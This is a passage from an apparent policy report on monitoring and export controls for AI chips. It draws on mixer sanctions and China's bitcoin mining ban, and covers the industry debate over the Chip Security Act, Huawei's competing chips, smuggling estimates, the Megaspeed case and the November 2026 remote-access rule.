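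However, many criminals also left Tornado Cash after the sanctions. TRM Labs' *Tornado Cash Volume Dramatically Reduced Post Sanctions* compared February to July 2022 with the same months of 2023. Total deposits fell about 85 per cent, from over $2.8 billion to $425 million, and illicit deposits fell about 77 per cent. TRM Labs says that the illicit share of deposits nearly doubled, but based on those two percentages it rose by only about half.

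Nadler and Schär (2023), in *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy*, cite estimates that almost 30 per cent of deposits before the sanctions came from illicit activity. On that basis, lawful deposits fell by 88 per cent, from about $1,960 million to $230 million, while illicit deposits fell from about $840 million to $190 million. The illicit share rose from 30 to about 45 per cent because lawful deposits fell proportionally more, but illicit deposits also fell sharply.

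Some of those who stayed moved large sums. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that 487 addresses deposited about $62.6 million in the first eight weeks after the sanctions, an average of almost $130,000 per address.

TRM Labs found that North Korean hackers had largely moved from Tornado Cash to other mixers. American authorities later sanctioned or seized some of those, and Wu and Bear report that by 2025 the most sophisticated criminals had mostly switched from mixers to other kinds of service. Tornado Cash still appealed to hackers, however. Wu and Bear also cite research in which attackers used it in 78 per cent of Ethereum-related security incidents up to mid-2025.

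When honest users leave a mixer, it also becomes less useful to the criminals who remain, because they relied on those users for cover. A developer using unmonitored chips gets no such cover from other customers, so it would lose little if they left. The exchanges are therefore a better guide to cloud computing than the mixer is. They suggest that most customers would accept an identity check and that a small group, riskier than average, would look elsewhere.

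### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining resembles AI training more closely than exchanges or mixers do, because miners fill warehouses with specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. The chips guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, and the first miner to solve it adds the next block to the blockchain and earns new bitcoin. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, which analysts measure in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

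China once dominated the industry. Earlier data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put its share of the world's hashrate at about 75 per cent in September 2019 and 44 per cent in May 2021, when the government began its crackdown. Authorities closed mines over the following weeks, and a blanket ban followed in September, according to Forkast. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes what its data showed next:

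| Country | Share, August 2021 | Share, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| China | about 0 | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Canada | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% |

China's reported share of the world's hashrate was practically zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.3 per cent in September, the month of the blanket ban. Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in secret within a month. The jump is explained by how Cambridge makes its estimates. Most miners join pools, which combine their machines' work and share the rewards. A few large pools tell Cambridge which countries their miners appear to connect from, and Cambridge applies those proportions to the whole network. Miners who hide their location are therefore counted in the wrong country. Germany and Ireland together had a reported 5 per cent share, although Cambridge knew of no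 significant mining in either.

Cambridge thinks that many Chinese miners kept mining through the crackdown but made their machines appear to be abroad, and that they took less trouble to hide once they felt safer. The totals support this. Cambridge's percentages imply that the world's hashrate rose by about 16 EH/s between August and September, while China's reported hashrate rose by 30 EH/s. Reported hashrate outside China must therefore have fallen by about 14 EH/s, even though the industry was recovering quickly. The most likely explanation is that machines in China had been counted in other countries' totals.

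A good deal of mining left China. The world's hashrate fell to 57 EH/s in late June 2021 but had nearly recovered by the end of the year. American hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June to 71 EH/s the following January, and Kazakhstan's peaked at 27 EH/s in October. These increases don't measure relocation alone, because they include new machines that had never been in China.

China's 44 per cent share of global hashrate in May 2021 came to roughly 70 EH/s, and its 21 per cent share the following January to about 40 EH/s. If both figures are right, a little over half of China's mining capacity was still there, or had been replaced, eight months after the crackdown began. The other 30 EH/s had moved abroad or shut down. Since American hashrate alone grew by 45 EH/s, much of the growth abroad must have come from new machines.

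By the definition used here, the ban probably backfired. Before it, much of China's mining was done fairly openly, at large sites that bought power from local suppliers. Afterwards, all 40 EH/s was illegal, and miners had strong reason to hide it. Unless more than half of the original 70 EH/s was already hidden, the ban increased the amount of hidden mining, even though it reduced the total. Chinese officials may have known more than Cambridge did, since power companies can notice unusual demand and local governments may have tolerated some mines.

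But this was an outright ban. A miner who came forward would have had to shut down, whereas one who only had to register could have kept working. Kazakhstan came closer to monitoring when it raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. Its hashrate fell from 27 EH/s in October to 25 EH/s in January, but power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown also forced miners to stop, so it's unclear how many left because of the rules.

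Miners could also hide more easily than most AI developers. Their machines hardly need to communicate with each other, so a miner can scatter them among small sites with their own electricity, while the chips training a large model need fast connections. But anyone can estimate bitcoin's total hashrate from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, and no such public total exists for AI training. Cambridge could see from the hashrate that the machines were running again, even when it had put them in the wrong country.

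## Whether buyers leave monitored American chips for other makers

Avoiding location checks on American AI chips is harder than avoiding China's ban on Bitcoin mining. Miners could hide the machines they already had, but a company that wants to avoid the checks needs another supplier whose chips are nearly as good. American industry groups say Chinese companies are ready to supply such chips, above all Huawei, the telecoms company that has become China's main designer of AI chips.

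### The industry's argument

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association with 80 member companies, makes the fullest case that tracking could drive buyers away from American chips. In a letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) warned that the Chip Security Act would let Chinese chipmakers advertise their products as free of tracking. America's partners would then have to choose between faster American chips and what they might see as the "more secure, privacy-protective, tracking-free Chinese option". On this argument, buyers could leave because they suspect that tracking exposes their information, even if it doesn't.

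Mike Flynn, a senior vice president at ITI, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that companies sometimes have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but that a government mandate would give the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology (Flynn 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). He called allies' fears about that technology unfounded but "very real", and pointed to a European Union proposal to assess the bloc's reliance on foreign cloud services. The Semiconductor Industry Association also warned of lost trust in American chips in a March 2026 statement carried by DQIndia (*Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*). Nvidia took a similar position in 2025, according to Transformer, treating backdoors and tracking as one problem because either could make foreign customers distrust its chips.

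ITI offered little evidence for its forecast. Its letter mentions "strong indications" that American companies would lose ground, but names no buyer that had left or threatened to. Most of its evidence concerns the growth of Chinese chip production, which it calls a direct reaction to American export controls. That would be displacement caused by denying chips to buyers, not by monitoring the chips. The European proposal concerns cloud services and arose before any American law required chip tracking.

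The industry is also divided. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, left ITI in September 2026 over the association's campaign to remove the Chip Security Act and two other export bills from the defence bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic uses AI chips and competes with Chinese developers, so it has less to lose from strict controls than a company that sells chips abroad.

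Nvidia itself has since started to require tracking. On 3 December, Huang told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. He also presented Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's tracking tool, as a way to catch smugglers. He was under heavy pressure over smuggling, so we can't infer from this that Nvidia expects to lose no customers over tracking. The requirement also blurs Flynn's distinction between commercial and government tracking, because a private company imposes it so that a government agency can carry out audits.

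### The supporters' reply

Supporters of tracking say buyers have little to fear from it. The CAIS Action Fund points out that the Chip Security Act would also accept on-site audits. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that experts convened by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, described early location checks as "coarse but useful", with a precision of a few hundred miles. Other estimates suggest much finer precision.

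The check would also be cheap. Transformer cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year in total. By comparison, 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips cost roughly $1.25 billion, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

These points address a buyer's questions about what the check reveals, but they do little to reassure a foreign official who suspects that the same software also does something else.

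Supporters also argue that demand for American chips exceeds supply. Huang said in November 2025 that Nvidia's chips for cloud companies were sold out, and when chips are this scarce, another customer will replace any that leaves. This is a good answer to the claim about lost sales, but American officials could still lose oversight. If a neocloud moves to Huawei, they can no longer check its chips, even if another customer buys the Nvidia chips it would have bought.

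Some supporters expect tracking to increase sales. ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* reports that six companies that track sensitive shipments told Congress the Act would make American chipmakers more competitive. These companies have a commercial interest in tracking, just as ITI's members have one in avoiding it.

The supporters' best argument is that rivals can't deliver comparable chips in large numbers. If so, buyers may resent tracking but still accept it.

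### China and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with American limits. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it is one-sixth as powerful as Nvidia's H200. In April 2025 the US government stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence, and in July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences. Nvidia reportedly ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC within weeks, which suggests that Chinese companies still wanted them.

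On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, though no law required it in the H20. It also claimed that American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Two weeks later, Durdu (2025) tied the allegations to the Chip Security Act in *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, a column for the state broadcaster CGTN.

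In August, according to press reports, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or security work. Nvidia then asked some suppliers to pause production. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April. It sold none to customers in China in the next quarter, when the licence requirement applied, and about $50 million in the quarter after that. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that large orders had not come because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

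This is the industry's best example. A proposal to track chips, which Congress had not passed, gave a foreign regulator a reason to turn buyers away from the H20, whether or not the chip contained a tracker.

But the regulator may have had reasons other than tracking. In mid-July Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that the plan was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting. In September the same regulator told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, reportedly because it had concluded that Chinese chips were now as good as the Nvidia chips China could legally buy.

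By August 2025 the US government had agreed to lift the ban and no tracking rule existed, but the sales did not return because the Chinese government was blocking them.

### China's older drive for self-sufficiency

China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made self-reliance a central aim of its industrial policy the following year, a decade before the Chip Security Act was introduced. The H200 later showed how strong this policy was. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences for H200 sales to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

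Tang and Tran found that the offer did not appear to be changing China's push to build its own AI industry. Beijing reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum amount of Chinese hardware, under a "70:30" ratio. This condition looks more like support for local chipmakers than a response to a backdoor, because buying Chinese chips as well doesn't make the American ones safer. It would, however, limit the damage if Washington ever found a way to switch the American chips off.

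Tang and Tran give the industry some support. The H200 licences require sellers to identify the chips' users, including remote users. Tang and Tran argue that conditions like these raise a country's counterintelligence concerns and can push it towards computing it controls itself. They think each further layer of monitoring may shorten the time American companies have influence over Chinese AI. Their judgement is informed by expert discussions, and nobody has measured the effect. But it's plausible that monitoring strengthened a policy China would have followed anyway.

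### How much China can supply

Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the export controls, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press in an interview quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34 per cent of China's market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

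Nvidia shipped 678,000 of these chips to China in those six months, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86 per cent, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of the same IDC report. Nvidia's shipments therefore fell by about 530,000 chips, while Huawei's rose by about 265,000.

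China Money Network attributes Nvidia's decline to American restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips and the approval Chinese companies need for imports. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, also links the rise of Chinese chipmakers to the government's drive for self-reliance. Neither mentions tracking as a cause. Distrust of American chips may be one reason for Beijing's policy, but these figures can't show how much it contributed.

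Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power. Huawei's main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, is rated at about four-fifths the speed of an H200. Assuming Huawei shipped only 910Cs, it supplied about four times as much computing power as Nvidia if all of Nvidia's chips were H20s, but only about two-thirds as much if they were all H200s. Nvidia's real mix is somewhere in between, and Huawei also sells weaker chips.

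Rated speed also makes Huawei's chips look better than they are in practice. Tang and Tran note that Nvidia's H200 has more mature software, works better in large clusters and does more work for the same electricity, though the gap narrows when engineers tune a Chinese system carefully. Training a very large model depends on all three. By July 2026 Chinese companies had more than half of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models (Li 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

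American officials have underestimated how many chips Huawei could deliver. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. IDC's figures imply that it shipped about 308,000 in the first six months. Some of those may have come from a stockpile. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. If so, Huawei's 2025 shipments exceeded what Chinese factories could make, and the growth since then is more impressive than the shipment figures suggest.

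Huawei published its chip plans in September 2025. Its Ascend 950, due in 2026, would have about half the rated speed of an H200 in a number format common in AI work. The Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, would match the H200 more than three years after the H200 went on sale. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems joins 384 chips and is faster than Nvidia's 72-chip rack from 2024, but uses about four times as much electricity. That is less of a problem in the Gulf, where energy is cheap, than in Singapore.

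Few of these chips seem to have left China. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, ITI's president cited Huawei's search for buyers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia as a sign of growing competition (Oxman, 2026). But the offers Bloomberg reported in 2025 were for only a few thousand chips. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 Huawei chips, but the government withdrew the announcement within about a day.

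In May 2025 the Commerce Department also discouraged foreign buyers directly, warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law, even outside the United States. A Malaysian company that switched from Nvidia to Huawei to avoid a location check would therefore get a slower chip and risk breaking American law. The warning makes it harder to judge how attractive Huawei's chips would be without it.

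### Gulf companies that chose American chips

The largest buyers in the Gulf have moved toward American chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had close ties to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. In late 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the American and Chinese sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under a security agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments. G42 reportedly agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems.

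In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor. These conditions required much more than a location check, but both companies still wanted the chips.

G42 accepted the cost of replacing working Chinese equipment with American equipment, and would now have to pay again to go back to Huawei. Alcatel did the reverse when it built "ITAR-free" satellites, which avoided American parts subject to export controls.

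But these companies could not get the same chips without monitoring, so we don't know how much they disliked the monitoring. G42 made its choice when Huawei had few chips to export and members of Congress were investigating G42's Chinese links. Both companies also have the backing of rich governments that want good relations with Washington for other reasons. A private neocloud in Indonesia might choose differently, especially if it had to wait a year for a licence.

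### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious American attempt to combine monitoring with denial was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. It divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Most countries fell in between, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. CSIS describes the limits for this middle tier:

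| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit, in H100 equivalents | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small buyer | 1,699 | Notify the US government |
| Whole country | 49,901 through 2027 | Obtain licences |
| Approved national company | about 320,000 by the end of 2027 | Meet security standards and cut supply ties with China |

Critics predicted that countries in the middle tier would gradually turn to China. CSIS argued this more cautiously. It accepted that Huawei was one to two generations behind Nvidia and so could not replace it in the short term, and it expected these countries to try for the top tier first. It worried more that some of them would take a "Third Way" and slowly build a less advanced AI industry that did not depend on Washington's goodwill. It also thought the rule would encourage openly published models by exempting them from its controls on trained models.

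Defenders of the rule replied that most countries would never reach the limits, because the United States and its closest allies already had more than three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity. CSIS thought this overlooked the effect on countries with ambitious plans, such as Malaysia, whose data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. It also argued that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to win.

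The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply. That same week, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates announced large deals for American chips. These deals fit the prediction that middle-tier countries would first seek better access, but they can't show whether buyers would have slowly drifted to other makers, because that would have taken years to appear. Many governments also expected the new administration to change the rule, so they had little reason to change their plans because of it.

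If the rule had taken effect, it might have helped to separate the effect of monitoring buyers from the effect of denying them chips. A company that needed 1,000 chips would only have had to notify the US government, while one that needed 60,000 would have reached its country's limit. If only large buyers had switched to other makers, the limits would have been the likely cause. If many small buyers had switched too, that would have been some evidence that notification itself put them off, although small buyers can also manage more easily with weaker chips.

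A narrower version of the dispute has returned with the remote-access rule of November 2026, which, according to Martin, requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, the sales executive who would gladly install the Fleet Intelligence tracking tool, told Martin that the licensing rules were time-consuming and risked "vilifying an entire region". This is only one seller's view, but if ITI's argument were right, we would expect him to object to the tracking tool rather than the licensing rules.

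### Who could switch

Chinese government bodies and state-funded data centres now have a usable substitute for American chips, and the government has reportedly told the data centres to use only Chinese ones. China's large internet companies can run many of their models, and train some, on Chinese chips, but they still prefer Nvidia for their most demanding training. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had failed to train a new model on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training.

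Outside China, buyers that want a few hundred chips to run existing models come closest to having a choice. They could use Huawei's chips if Huawei has any to spare and they accept the legal risk. Start-ups in South Korea also sell chips for running models. A neocloud that objects only to Nvidia's tracking tool could buy from AMD, but the Chip Security Act would cover advanced chips exported by any American company.

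A neocloud that needs tens of thousands of chips for training has no good alternative to American suppliers today, but that could change by about 2029. If Huawei's shipments kept growing by 86 per cent a year, they would reach about 2 million chips in the first half of 2028, roughly as many as all of China bought in the first half of 2026. This illustrates the pace and is not a forecast, because shortages of advanced memory and manufacturing capacity could slow Huawei down. Chinese buyers would also probably take most of the chips, but even a tenth of them could equip several large data centres in Southeast Asia or the Gulf.

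Medium-sized buyers could have other suppliers by the time the Act's stronger mechanisms become compulsory, which is a problem for supporters of tracking. Outside China, developers of the most advanced models would probably be the last to get a substitute, because they need the best chips in the largest numbers.

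## Chip smuggling and computing rented abroad

Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips can use Huawei's, buy American chips smuggled into China, or rent chips in other countries. Smuggling and renting are both large trades, but the dates suggest that they aren't evidence that monitoring the chip supply pushes developers toward unmonitored alternatives. Washington began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, four years before Nvidia announced that any of its customers would have to verify where their chips were.

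### Estimates of the smuggled total

The best-known estimate of smuggling, from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible inputs to produce a range of results. The researchers simulated small traders who resell chips from third countries, and larger cloud companies abroad that buy in bulk and send some of the chips on to China. Where they could, they took inputs such as the number of these companies and the size of their orders from known cases, but the data were limited.

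Six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' own stock figures imply a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. The range is so wide that smuggling may have undone much of American policy or hardly affected it.

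Prices are better evidence of buyers' motives than the totals are. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. The CSIS figure quoted earlier implies an ordinary price of about $25,000. The two prices aren't quite comparable, because the higher one includes the servers, but the buyer still seems to have paid a large premium. A company might well pay that for chips it can't get any other way, but it seems very unlikely to pay it to avoid a location check.

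Later evidence makes the bottom of CNAS's range look too low. In a joint statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". Even $2 billion would buy 40,000 chips at $50,000 each. However, these are accusations, and the shipments may span several years and include more expensive chips.

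Nvidia used to say it had found no evidence of diversion, meaning the transfer of chips to a forbidden buyer or country. But at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026), he blamed a complicated supply chain in which "there are sources of leakages" and denied that Nvidia had ever knowingly diverted chips.

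Huang did not give senators a number. McGuire calls his answers evasive in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. But Nvidia may not know the number, since a chip maker can lose track of its products after a resale or two. In his written statement, Huang said that smuggling was too complex for any company to stop alone.

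### Megaspeed

Many of the senators' questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought huge numbers of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. Journalists and some American politicians have accused it of sending chips to China. Megaspeed denies breaking any law. American and Singaporean investigations were still open in late November 2026, and neither government had announced that it had found the chips went there.

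In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended its ban on advanced chip sales to cover companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. About three weeks later, according to *New York Times* reporting that McGuire summarises, a holding company owned by Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, transferred Megaspeed to a newly incorporated Singapore company. She is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

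The money came largely from customers, above all Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Alibaba owns a Singapore company called Apex Enterprise Solutions. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes corporate records showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment and other assets to Apex in June 2024, as security in case it failed to meet its obligations. A customer that pays far in advance may reasonably want such a pledge, so the agreement isn't in itself a sign of wrongdoing. Culper Research, an American short-seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases.

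Reuters later obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They list $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). They include a $1.52 billion order from Apex for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The systems cost about $3.5 million each, so they were probably racks of 72 chips, or roughly 32,000 chips in total. The order amended an existing agreement under which Apex would use the computing remotely. Reuters found nothing in the records about hardware reaching China or about who ultimately used it. The $13.3 billion total includes orders and deposits, so it doesn't show how many chips Megaspeed received.

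The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. Singapore's police opened a separate one in February 2025, to find out whether servers declared as going to Malaysia had gone on elsewhere. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, when American officials came to inspect the company. The US Departments of Commerce and Justice say their investigators carried out this inspection jointly with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore's police then asked for American help in getting information from Supermicro, an American server supplier, and say they have received little.

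Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that same month. Mollman reports that Jensen Huang explained the decision by saying that inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had left the impression that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies.

The parties disagree about what the inspections found. Megaspeed said in a December 2025 statement that checks by American officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Malaysia denies having cleared the company (Tan, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026). Jensen Huang told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but he has acknowledged a personal relationship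 with Alice Huang, so his opinion is not disinterested.

In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but they gave her a stern warning for providing information she knew to be inaccurate about her role in the company. This outcome does not settle whether anyone broke American export law, which Singapore doesn't enforce.

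On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything subject to American export rules, and officials will presume that applications should be denied. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says that it has never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions.

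The known facts therefore fit two accounts. At least some of the hardware may have gone on to China, which would be smuggling, or it may have stayed in Southeast Asia while Chinese companies used it over the internet, which American rules largely allowed at the time.

### Renting in a third country

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over the internet, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. This interpretation allowed an engineer in Shanghai to rent a restricted chip in a Malaysian data centre, even though the data centre could not send the chip to Shanghai.

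The legality of renting computing abroad became less clear in 2023, when new rules restricted shipments of chips acquired on behalf of Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, calls the government's current claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements "contestable". Many companies evidently believed that renting was lawful. Reuters reported that Apex alone paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing in Southeast Asia.

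American officials can probably monitor a Chinese developer more easily if it rents chips abroad than if it trains on its own chips in China. Renting leaves contracts, bills and usage records with an operator in a third country that needs American suppliers, while a developer using its own chips in China leaves no comparable records outside the country. But until November 2026, American export law did not routinely provide officials with those records, so most of this advantage went unused.

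### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The United States closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent is headquartered in one of those places. Officials will decide each application on its merits. Recommendation systems like those of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

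"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 handling 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A customer with 758 H100s could train the 100-billion-parameter model from the start of this report, but it would take more than eleven months, compared with about 26 days on 10,000 H100s. If Apex's Blackwell order was for 32,000 chips, it was more than 40 times the limit, even before accounting for Blackwell chips being faster than H100s.

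The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one facility. An operator can't count one large service as several small ones by spreading it across buildings. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after its chips arrive. Operators that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

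A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because officials see a high risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence if the sale meets certain reporting requirements.

The rule mainly denies access, but it also leads to a good deal of monitoring. Data centres and exporters must investigate who their customers are, including indirect owners in China and the other listed countries. This resembles the know-your-customer duty that the Commerce Department proposed for American cloud companies in 2024, but it also covers operators abroad. Officials also receive licence applications, though not for Chinese customers below the limit. Providers must still know enough about those customers to be sure that no licence is needed.

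The first legal advice suggests how operators may respond. Morrison Foerster told companies with several sites to assess whether the government might count those sites together. It also told them to consider separating computing for customers headquartered in China and the other listed countries from their other computing.

This advice appeared on the day the rule took effect, so it shows what a careful firm thought worth considering, not what any operator has done. Separate facilities for Chinese customers would be easier for an operator to count and for an inspector to check. But an operator could also reorganise mainly to reduce the total counted under the rule, and officials would then see fewer applications with no reduction in computing. Morrison Foerster also calls the threshold and the method of adding sites together key issues for companies to raise in public comments, which suggests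 that firms began examining exactly where the threshold fell as soon as it was set.

### What location verification would add

None of these licences would let officials know whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching China and other forbidden destinations, though it says the exact volume is unknown. It concludes that location verification would improve enforcement by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost".

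They compared methods for accuracy, security, how far an inspector could trust the result, and how easily the check could be repeated. They prefer timed pings from landmark servers, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They consider pings more robust than stock-management software, video inspections or asking owners to mail in chips for examination. Inspectors can do more than a ping can, but pings become cheaper by comparison as the number of chips grows. The estimate above of at most $12.5 million a year covers only the landmark servers. CSET's system would also need servers to collect the results and people to investigate them.

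CSET warns that location checks have significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention. Chips can change hands several times, so CSET recommends that one body keep track of where each chip should be and report any that is elsewhere. It also recommends that an independent organisation, certified by the Bureau, run the servers, because a company with an interest in the results should not produce them. Nvidia sells the chips and also provides Fleet Intelligence, so it appears to have the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid. CSET suggests letting companies try different methods at first, and making one compulsory only after a testing period.

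The Megaspeed case shows the value and limits of a location check. Singapore's police have spent more than a year and a half trying to find out whether servers left Malaysia. If the chips had responded to location pings, investigators could have quickly ruled out many of them and concentrated on the rest. But the check would have found nothing wrong if every chip had stayed in Malaysia while Alibaba used it remotely.

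CNAS also recommended location checks in 2025, partly because they would produce better data on the scale of smuggling. Better data would help a lot, because the existing estimate ranges from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. Officials can't see most smuggled chips now, so they would lose little information if the checks pushed smugglers to unmonitored alternatives. They could lose more if the checks pushed away lawful buyers, whom they can currently see.

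### Denial with little monitoring behind it

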